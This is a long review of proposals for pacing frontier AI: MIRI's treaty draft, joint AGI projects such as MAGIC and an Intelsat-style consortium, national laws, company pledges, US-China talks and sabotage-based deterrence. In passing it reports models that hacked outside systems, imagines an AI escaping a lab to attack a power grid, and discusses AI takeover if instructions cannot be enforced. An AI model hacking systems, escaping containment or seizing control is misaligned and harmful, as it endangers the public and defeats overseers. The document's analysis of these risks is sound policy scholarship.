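The research ban also has a newer problem. The draft lets people keep running existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help suggests that current models can. If so, the agency would have to watch what people ask existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than watching for new training runs. Barnett also argues that restricting human researchers would achieve far less once AI could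 do the research itself.

### From sanctions to air strikes

The technical body would have no force of its own. If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the treaty and began working towards superintelligence, members would start with measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not annex territory, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

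A country could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. This clause is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it tested nuclear weapons.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft presents all this as a way to avoid war. Even without a treaty, governments that understood the danger might attack a rival's project, and the treaty would give them inspections and a disputes procedure to try first. This argument is plausible for a small country with one illegal data centre. Between the United States and China, the last resort would be an attack by one nuclear power on another. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it would need both countries' votes, so either could block a finding against itself.

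MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back countries that refused to join. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. The coalition's control would weaken if other countries learned to make such chips or if training a dangerous model came to require fewer of them.

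### The costs that the authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose military and commercial secrets, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. In the 2025 talk, Scher compared the money at stake with that in the Montreal Protocol. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion when states agreed to phase them out, while Nvidia alone was valued at $4 trillion on the stock market. The general reply is that a race to superintelligence would be worse than any of these drawbacks.

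They also concede that a government could abuse the powers the treaty requires. A state that tracks researchers and concentrates computing in a few monitored places has tools a dictator would want. They reply that without a treaty, control of a superintelligence might fall to one to ten people, with few checks on them. This is a strong answer if the alternative is a superintelligence that obeys its owners. It is weaker if AI keeps improving gradually and many companies and countries share it, because the treaty would then create new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that might not have happened.

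A further objection is that society could adapt by building defences, as it has against other dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect some attacks to stay cheaper than any defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while.

The largest obstacle is that neither government wants the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest working up to one, first with hotlines and shared information, then with advance notice of large training runs, and only later with limits. They think leaders would act if they understood the risk, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its owner too, unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage over rivals.

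For the treaty to last, both governments would have to doubt that they could control a superintelligence. A government that expected to control its own would have a strong reason to keep developing it while its rival stopped.

### When a ban would end

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists among the signatories Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Their agreement shows that the idea can appeal to both sides of American politics, but signing a statement is much easier than shutting down a training run.

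Neither condition comes with a test, so it is unclear how many scientists would have to agree, or whether "the public" includes people in China. Scher and colleagues suggest somewhat firmer conditions, such as a research field with a record of solving safety problems over several years and strong controls against misuse, but leave the details open. The United States and China would also both have to agree before the Council could relax the ban, so a deadlock would keep it in place.

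Past treaties offer little guidance on when a cap on AI development should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. Finke recommended capping training compute for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify when developers could safely go further. A cap that simply expired on a fixed date would be easier to check, but AI companies would know when to be ready to race again.

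Some AI companies hope for a much shorter wait because they expect AI to do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may not be able to solve the problem, and that much more capable AI may already be too dangerous to use. They accept that a halt of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but want the option of a longer one.

Even five years may be hard to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower as a game in which either can cheat in secret. As computing power grows, a cheater needs less time to reach the frontier at which development was paused, so the other side has less time to respond. In the paper's example, the two countries have reason to cooperate for only about 19 months, or about 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved. The exact figures depend on the example, but the mechanism is a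 serious problem for a halt of decades. The MIRI draft would partly address it by letting the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

### Milder designs

Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that also wants to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti's plan would start with a ban in the United States, followed by a treaty. Its members would verify one another's compliance and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who pursued superintelligence anyway. Miotti does not propose military strikes. Koopmanschap and Barten list ControlAI's compute limit as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. *Local detours on a narrow path* criticised the group's plan for relying on national regulators that are independent of politicians, and used Chinese cases to show how such enforcement can fail.

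*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with the superpowers' reluctance differently, by having middle powers sign a binding agreement first. Their agreement could put pressure on the United States and China but would not itself restrain either.

A certification scheme would require less of governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and enforcement met an agreed minimum. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well states oversee their airlines.

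The scheme would enforce its rules through trade. If a country let its companies train risky models without supervision, it would lose its certificate, and certified countries would refuse to import goods that had such AI anywhere in their supply chain. They could also stop selling it AI chips. Countries might have to enforce these bans to keep their own certificates, so a government that was lenient with an ally would put its own trade at risk. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter private laboratories, which would make the scheme easier for governments to accept.

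But certification would slow AI only if members agreed on standards strict enough to slow it. Trager and colleagues also left out military and intelligence projects, because they expected arms control to take longer. A government determined to build AGI could move the work into a military programme. The threat of lost trade would be weakest against the United States and China, whose markets and technology other countries need most.

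Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposed a body closer to what people usually mean by UN control. It would operate under UN auspices, with a general assembly and an executive council. It would ban unauthorised AGI development and run an international research programme whose benefits would go to all countries. Poorer countries would have more of a say than under MIRI's council of two, and more reason to join.

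However, Christoph's technical definition of AGI development is much too broad. It includes training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is less than a tenth of MIRI's limit. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model that was nowhere near AGI, took more than that. The organisation would also need five to seven years to become fully operational. Even at the slowest rate that Barnett cites, algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed for a given model a hundredfold in less time.

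## The case for a single joint international project

A treaty agency can only hold back projects that other people run. Some advocates of a slower pace want governments to jointly own a single AGI project and ban all others. Those governments would set the pace by deciding when to train the next model, and they could wait without a competitor overtaking them.

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, sketched one version in April 2023 in a Financial Times essay about what he called God-like AI. He imagined an "island", a sealed facility that would be the only legal place to build such a system. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), the essay also urged companies to collaborate, invest more in safety research and accept some government oversight. That October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed something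 similar to the island in more detail. Others talk of a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that about two dozen states jointly own. The most concrete design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, who modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

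| | Who joins | Who decides | What is banned outside | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's island | Governments, through a body like CERN | Not worked out | All other attempts to build "God-like AI" | Companies could sell systems proven safe |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs, ideally including the US and China | No voting rule | Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | All members, equitably |
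| CERN for AI, European version | European states | Undecided; CERN gives each member state one vote | Nothing | Europe's public, researchers and firms |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders led by the US; others, including China, may buy in | Votes follow investment, with a US majority, but major decisions need allies | Unapproved training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Investors, with a tenth of the shares for countries that comply |

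### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues also thought that testing a model after it is finished is too late. They wanted someone to monitor training throughout and be able to stop it, which they thought required a single facility. They suggested Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. The facility's computers would not be connected to the internet, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison.

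MAGIC's pace would depend on proving its models safe. Researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, and look for designs that were equally capable and provably safe. They would build something slightly more capable only after finding one, and if they failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. No developer has since shown how to prove that such a model is safe, so MAGIC would probably still be on its first step. In practice the plan is close to MIRI's halt, except that it adds a joint laboratory.

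Members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above the limit, and would keep AI chips from countries that stayed out. So the project would not replace the treaty agency's work, and the plan would have the same problems with hidden data centres and improving algorithms.

As a reward for joining, members would receive a share of MAGIC's results. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems such as cancer, because a discovery costs almost nothing to copy and every member could have it. Sharing a general-purpose system is riskier. Ho and colleagues warned that a body set up to spread access to advanced AI might also spread its dangerous uses. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let many countries join the ban but admit few people to the research, so most members would have to trust those few people's account of what they were building.

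They set political feasibility aside and gave no rule for how members would decide that a system was safe enough to go further, although that decision would set the pace of development. *Taking control* (2023), a later version of the plan, promised democratic oversight and said that development would proceed once world leaders and AI experts judged it safe and beneficial. American and Chinese leaders could easily disagree about that.

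### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes between a shared computing centre for any large research project, a laboratory that trains leading models, and a laboratory that works only on safety. None of these has to be a monopoly.

The version with the most political support is European. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to pool Europe's AI research as CERN pooled its physics research. It argues that Europe cannot rely on foreign companies to make AI trustworthy and should build its own models. Building them would add a competitor without removing any. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that a project built for public benefit would avoid many of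 the pressures that drive private companies to race. But it also says the project may be the EU's last chance to catch up, which is a reason to hurry.

A safety laboratory would be less provocative, but Ho and colleagues doubted that companies would give it enough access to their models. They also thought its researchers might do more good inside those companies.

CERN is also a poor precedent for a monopoly because it never had to forbid rivals. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a competing collider until 2011. Hausenloy and colleagues pointed out that CERN has sole control of the Large Hadron Collider, its largest machine, but that is because nobody else has paid for another one. Particle physics also offers little profit or military advantage to anyone who breaks away, while the temptation to pursue both with AGI is enormous.

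### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat is a closer match because its members agreed to restrict competitors. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States led in satellite technology in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone, but it chose a joint one largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War. AT&T planned its own system, but most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to serve other regions.

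Intelsat was set up quickly. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, and the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement two years later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for favourable early terms. The permanent agreement of 1973 cut its share of the votes from a majority to at most 40 per cent.

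The interim agreement ruled out separate regional systems, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union never joined, however, and in 1971 it set up its own system, Intersputnik. Intersputnik did Intelsat no harm and stayed small, partly because Soviet satellite technology lagged and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. But an AGI project outside the monopoly could make the monopoly pointless, so the comparison with Intelsat is weakest on rival projects, the issue that matters most for managing the pace of AGI development.

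Forethought acknowledged other differences. The US government controlled all American rockets, whereas private companies own nearly all AI chips. AGI would also have far more important military uses than communications satellites, which makes governments less willing to share it. AGI is the easier case in one respect, because the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese firms to make its chips and so has more reason to include allies.

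MacAskill's nine founding countries are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. He left out China because he presumed the United States would refuse it as a founder, and left out Taiwan so that China might join later. Companies would develop the AI under contract. Outsiders would need approval to train a model above the limit, along with checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

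Countries that complied without joining would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade. Half of the shares reserved for compliant countries would be divided according to population. If every country complied, India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would hold about 0.9 per cent of the project from this pool, compared with 52 per cent for the United States.

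The plan would speed AI up at first, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wanted a lead big enough to let the project pause for months at a time once AI began to improve itself, and he was willing to accept earlier AGI to get it. He expected the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Ten times that is about a third of what the US economy produces in a year, and he doubted that governments could easily agree to spend it.

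### How a project could become a world government

MacAskill wants several governments in charge partly because he thinks the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. He and Rose Hadshar, a colleague at Forethought, make that argument in four steps in their note.

1. *The project controls the AGI's instructions.* Developers write a specification of how a model should behave, and the project's governing board would probably have the final say over its content and meaning. This step fails if developers cannot make AGI follow instructions, in which case the AI itself might take over. It also fails if outsiders hold a veto over the specification that the board cannot remove.
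2. *AGI leads quickly to superintelligence.* AGI could speed up recursive self-improvement until it became an "intelligence explosion". The explosion would have to be fast, last a long time and need little from anyone outside the project. Shortages of chips, slow experiments or diminishing returns could each prevent it.
3. *Superintelligence gives the project a decisive advantage before anyone can respond.* Besides disarming other countries and holding back competitors, the project might automate nearly the whole economy and build its own army. This would not happen if a rival were close behind or stole the model. Other governments might also demand access, by threatening war or by withholding the equipment that makes chips.
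4. *The project keeps its advantage.* It could instead release the model publicly or hand it to political leaders. By this point, though, nobody could make it do so.

The second step needs the most evidence. The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic shows that the process has begun, but it is far short of an explosion. It also gives no company a lasting lead if competitors get similar help.

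A private company is the least likely to complete all four steps, because its own government could watch and seize it. A coalition is more likely to complete them than a single government, since it would have more military power, could control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside to oppose it. A joint project would therefore make a de facto world government more likely, though one person would be less likely to control it.

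*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a forum version of the note, illustrates the second effect with a deliberately simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If the leaders of four countries would all have to collude to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent. This holds only if the risks are independent. A forum commenter warned about failures that happen together, and democracies do influence one another. If the same political movement won power in all four countries, the true figure could be much nearer to 20 per cent.

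### Compared with what?

MacAskill compared his design with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of a joint project | Disadvantages of a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Limits any one country's power, is more legitimate, shares benefits and may have a longer lead | More bureaucratic, and harder to keep secure |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing, more time to deal with risks, and perhaps better security | Concentrates power and may reduce innovation |
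| UN-led project | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

MacAskill tentatively judged a joint project the best of the feasible options. He hesitated mainly because nobody had run anything like it, a bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he wrote that he had since become more hesitant. He now gave more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion would be muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI do what people intend. If both happened, much of the reason for a monopoly would disappear.

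MacAskill still argued for a coalition in an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), calling it safer than any single actor. This is consistent with his doubts, because a coalition could be safer than one government but worse than several companies under good laws.

### China and the danger of having only one

Forethought's earlier paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), made some of the best arguments against a monopoly. It concluded, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good.

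One reason was that Beijing might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. The merger might not even give the West more time to be careful, because politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause, however large their lead.

MacAskill's reply is to make it attractive for China to stay out or buy in. The offer is weak, because the United States would hold most of the votes and China would have to rely on a promise from the organisation best placed to break it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposed a US-led project with allies. It would start with a pilot, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. That order gives the allies something to bargain with, but it also gives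 China several years of warning. A plan by the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, calls for a deal among all the major powers to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This avoids provoking China by excluding it, but it requires China's consent, which MacAskill's design was meant to make unnecessary.

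The other reason was the risk of concentrating power in one project. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, including a model secretly built to be loyal to one person. They also have to sell their best systems to keep their customers, which gives more people access to advanced capabilities. A single project could reproduce some of these benefits by letting many firms adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from political lobbying. But the project might drop such rules once it was powerful enough, while a company can't remove its competitors by choice.

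MacAskill and Hadshar answered that they expected a government to step in anyway if a private company came close to AGI, and then to set up a project in haste and without allies. If they are right, the alternative to a joint project is a national one, and the joint project looks considerably better. The 2024 note denied that centralisation was inevitable. If Washington can instead regulate several companies well and leave them in competition, the case for a single project is much weaker.

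## The case for national rules, company limits and deals between leading powers

Opponents of a global authority argue that just two governments, the American and the Chinese, could set the pace of AI development by regulating firms on their own territory. A global body would add about 190 other governments to the negotiation. None of them could stop an American or Chinese training run, but each could delay the rules or ask for something in return for its vote.

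Global bodies are also slow. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* says many of the UN's procedures date from "an era of telegrams". National law is slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. But a treaty usually takes longer, because governments have to negotiate it before their legislatures can ratify it.

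Global regulation would also hold back innovation and limit liberty. Regulators often know too little to weigh benefits against risks, and a global regulator's errors would apply everywhere. If France banned a harmless medical AI system, the French could see Germans using it safely and demand a change. Under a worldwide ban, there would be no such country to compare with. A researcher who finds a national rule oppressive can also move abroad, which wouldn't help if the rule were global.

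These are good arguments against a body that includes every state and regulates all of AI. They are weaker against MIRI's council of two, which is as small as any bilateral deal. A national government with power over every data centre could abuse that power too.

### American and Russian objections

President Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, and refused to hold back a technology that he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). At the Security Council the next day, Kratsios warned against a "drift toward global governance" and said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The policy was already in place by June, when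 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, urged governments in a speech to see AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict (IANS, 2026, *US rejects global AI governance*).

The same administration has restricted AI heavily at home. It used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a limited release of GPT-5.6. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the arrangement a secret, de facto licensing system. The United States therefore objects more to others controlling AI than to control itself.

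Russia's delegate told the Council that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. Any international dialogue, the delegate said, should be between governments, open to all and based on consensus. Russia's mission said that Western countries dominate the Council and would use it to impose an approach that protects their lead in AI, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia can veto any binding decision there, so it is probably worried about who sets the agenda. It is willing to use other parts of the UN. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-drafted AI resolution over Western opposition, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

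A consensus rule gives every state a veto, so Russia's preferred process would be even easier to block than the Security Council. The governments most willing to accept binding rules have less to give up. Before the Assembly opened, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but the United States and China did not join them.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

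Companies might act together if governments will not. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not say what the tools should be or when anyone should use them and, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

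They looked to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful rival. Events that summer support this concern. After their models hacked outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models. According to the Center for American Progress, they largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause. OpenAI had pledged to stop development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its own policy. Several outside experts told Fortune that the July break-in might have crossed that line, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether it had.

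Amodei went further on 12 September by calling on companies to slow down now. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown, and Trump called the existential threat a "hoax".

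Agreeing on what to measure is harder than agreeing to slow down. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure for the limits they proposed in November. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two of those words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

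Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on this measure in December and offered to work with OpenAI, but he raised three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

1. *Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable.* A model can predict text no better than another and still be much better at finding a security flaw or running an experiment.
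2. *It is easy to game.* A developer could, for example, train a model to spread its bets. If it gave the same two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, its perplexity would double to 8. It could still rank the possible words in the same order, so it would look weaker than it was.
3. *It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.* This is training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It can add ability without improving text prediction, so a company at its perplexity limit would have a reason to do more of it.

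The third objection is the most serious for safety. Companies under a perplexity limit would shift effort to forms of progress that perplexity does not measure. A broader set of tests would be harder to game, though companies would have to keep replacing the tests once models could pass them.

A company that broke such an agreement would face bad publicity, critical reports from outside evaluators and perhaps resignations, but nobody could order it to stop. Its competitors could also speed up again, which would punish it but end the slowdown. The companies might need the government's permission to cooperate, since competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Anthropic has asked for a mechanism for coordinated pacing that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

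### National law

A national government can compel a company that refuses to accept limits, which other companies cannot do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacked the bill's breadth in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the process that developers fear most, but regulators would have to decide how much AI assistance turns ordinary programming into recursive self-improvement.

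In his June essay, Amodei proposed rules closer to those for aircraft. An independent tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Its power would be limited to those four risks, which is meant to stop officials from punishing companies they dislike. But like any licence that applies only to release, this would not cover a company's internal use of its models. Amodei accepted that more aggressive rules might be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

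Timing is a problem even where lawmakers have acted. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 does not require outside audits of frontier models until January 2028. Amodei predicted in June 2026 that AI might match a country of geniuses after another year or two of scaling, so the first compulsory audits could begin at about the time AI reaches that level.

National law offers the clearest way of these options to deal with a domestic company that breaks the rules, because courts can fine the company, seize its computers or jail its directors. It has much less reach abroad. Export controls can make chips harder to get, but an American statute cannot close a laboratory in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the reason not to pause at all: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

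### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Center for American Progress pointed out that this remark could mean that the United States would pause if China did, or that it would carry on regardless. Game theorists distinguish the two cases by how each side ranks the outcomes.

| | If both prefer a joint pause to racing alone | If both prefer racing alone to a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for each side | Both pause | It races while the other pauses |
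| Second best | It races while the other pauses | Both pause |
| What it should do if it knows the other will pause | Pause | Race |
| What a deal must supply | Proof that the other side has paused | Proof, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating |

A government that fears losing control of its own AI is in the first position, while one that expects to control it and so dominate its rival is in the second. A deal is therefore much easier if leaders on both sides come to fear losing control.

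The think tank argued that the Chinese Communist Party might see an uncontrolled AI as a threat to its rule, and that it probably worries more about a hurried American laboratory than about its own companies. According to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), by September Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. Xi had said in a speech that AI must stay under human control.

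Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster wrote in a post that China and the United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that any rules the United States proposed should bind American companies as firmly as Chinese ones. Many observers read the post as a statement of Beijing's conditions. American officials had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Each side also had an older grievance. The United States accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models to copy their abilities, and China objects to American controls on chips.

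The talks have since produced several announcements, which differ in how firm they are.

| Subject | What is on record |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (September 2026) | The US government announced both after Trump and Xi met |
| "Joint guardrails" (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Trump said that the leaders had agreed some were necessary, without details |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" (Shenzhen) | The phrase appears in China's account of the talks |
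| Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI (Shenzhen) | Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to this, but no written statement released after the talks includes it |

*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported the September announcements. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported the two governments' differing accounts of Shenzhen, and *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported the claim about military decisions. Neither government has committed in writing to slow down, limit training or let the other inspect its laboratories. Even the unwritten promise about military decisions concerns how armies use AI, so it would not affect how fast anyone develops it.

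The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the channel works only if someone answers, and the Center for American Progress acknowledged that emergency lines between the two countries have a mixed history.

Amodei suggested to the Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Few governments would give up much by accepting such a ban. The leading powers would give up far more by accepting a limit on the most capable models, so agreement on the ban would be little evidence that they would accept the limit.

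If one side broke a bilateral deal, the other could tighten export controls, impose sanctions or resume its own development. The United States and China are each strong enough to hurt the other this way, which gives a bilateral deal an advantage over an agreement between companies. But the wronged side would first have to detect the breach, and resuming development would restart the race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

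Some strategists think rivals will restrain one another without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale.

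1. If one state races to superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate them all.
2. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.
3. They also have the means. They could quietly corrupt a training run, hack the data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it.
4. Each state knows this, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

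Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that the great powers were already close to this position, but that keeping it stable would take care. They proposed that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid mistakes. They doubted that voluntary pauses by companies could change how states compete.

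MAIM deals with defectors directly, because rivals would wreck their projects, and it needs no treaty, world body or trust. But critics doubt that states could judge when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argued that governments would struggle to see how close a rival was to superintelligence. They could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project. Judging when to act is harder than in nuclear deterrence, which mostly concerns an attack nobody could overlook, because no clear event separates an ordinary training run from a bid for superintelligence.

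Sabotage may also be less effective than it seems. Bombing a data centre delays a project, but copies of a finished model can survive elsewhere. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to scatter and hide its computers. Its progress would then be harder to see, and its rivals would have reason to strike earlier. As with the air strikes in MIRI's draft, an attack on an American or Chinese site would risk nuclear war.

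MAIM also would not necessarily slow AI down. It is meant to deter one state from pulling far ahead, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted vigorous competition as well as deterrence. If the United States and China advanced side by side, neither would be making a bid for dominance, and they could reach a dangerous technology together without either giving the other a reason to attack.

### Letting rivals own shares

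Selling a rival country part of the company is a gentler way to reduce its fear. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed that one or more companies develop AGI under the law of a host country and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. He thought existing arrangements already roughly fit this model. In one version, a single American company would lead, and any foreign country could own up to a limit such as 20 per cent. A government that profits from the leading company has less reason to resent it and perhaps less reason to race against it.

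Bostrom doubted that the UN could run an AGI project. The people who would have to pay for such a project, or give up power to it, have little reason to agree, and international organisations are often too slow to compete with companies. No international organisation runs a leading AI project today.

He also argued that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compared the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they owned the project in equal shares and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimated the figure for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal but still leaves most of the world with almost nothing.

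Owning shares does not guarantee control. Bostrom gives the example of a company with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 60 per cent of the shares were in the first class, 39 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third, holders of the third class would have 69 per cent of the votes. Bostrom wanted votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but existing owners would have to agree to that.

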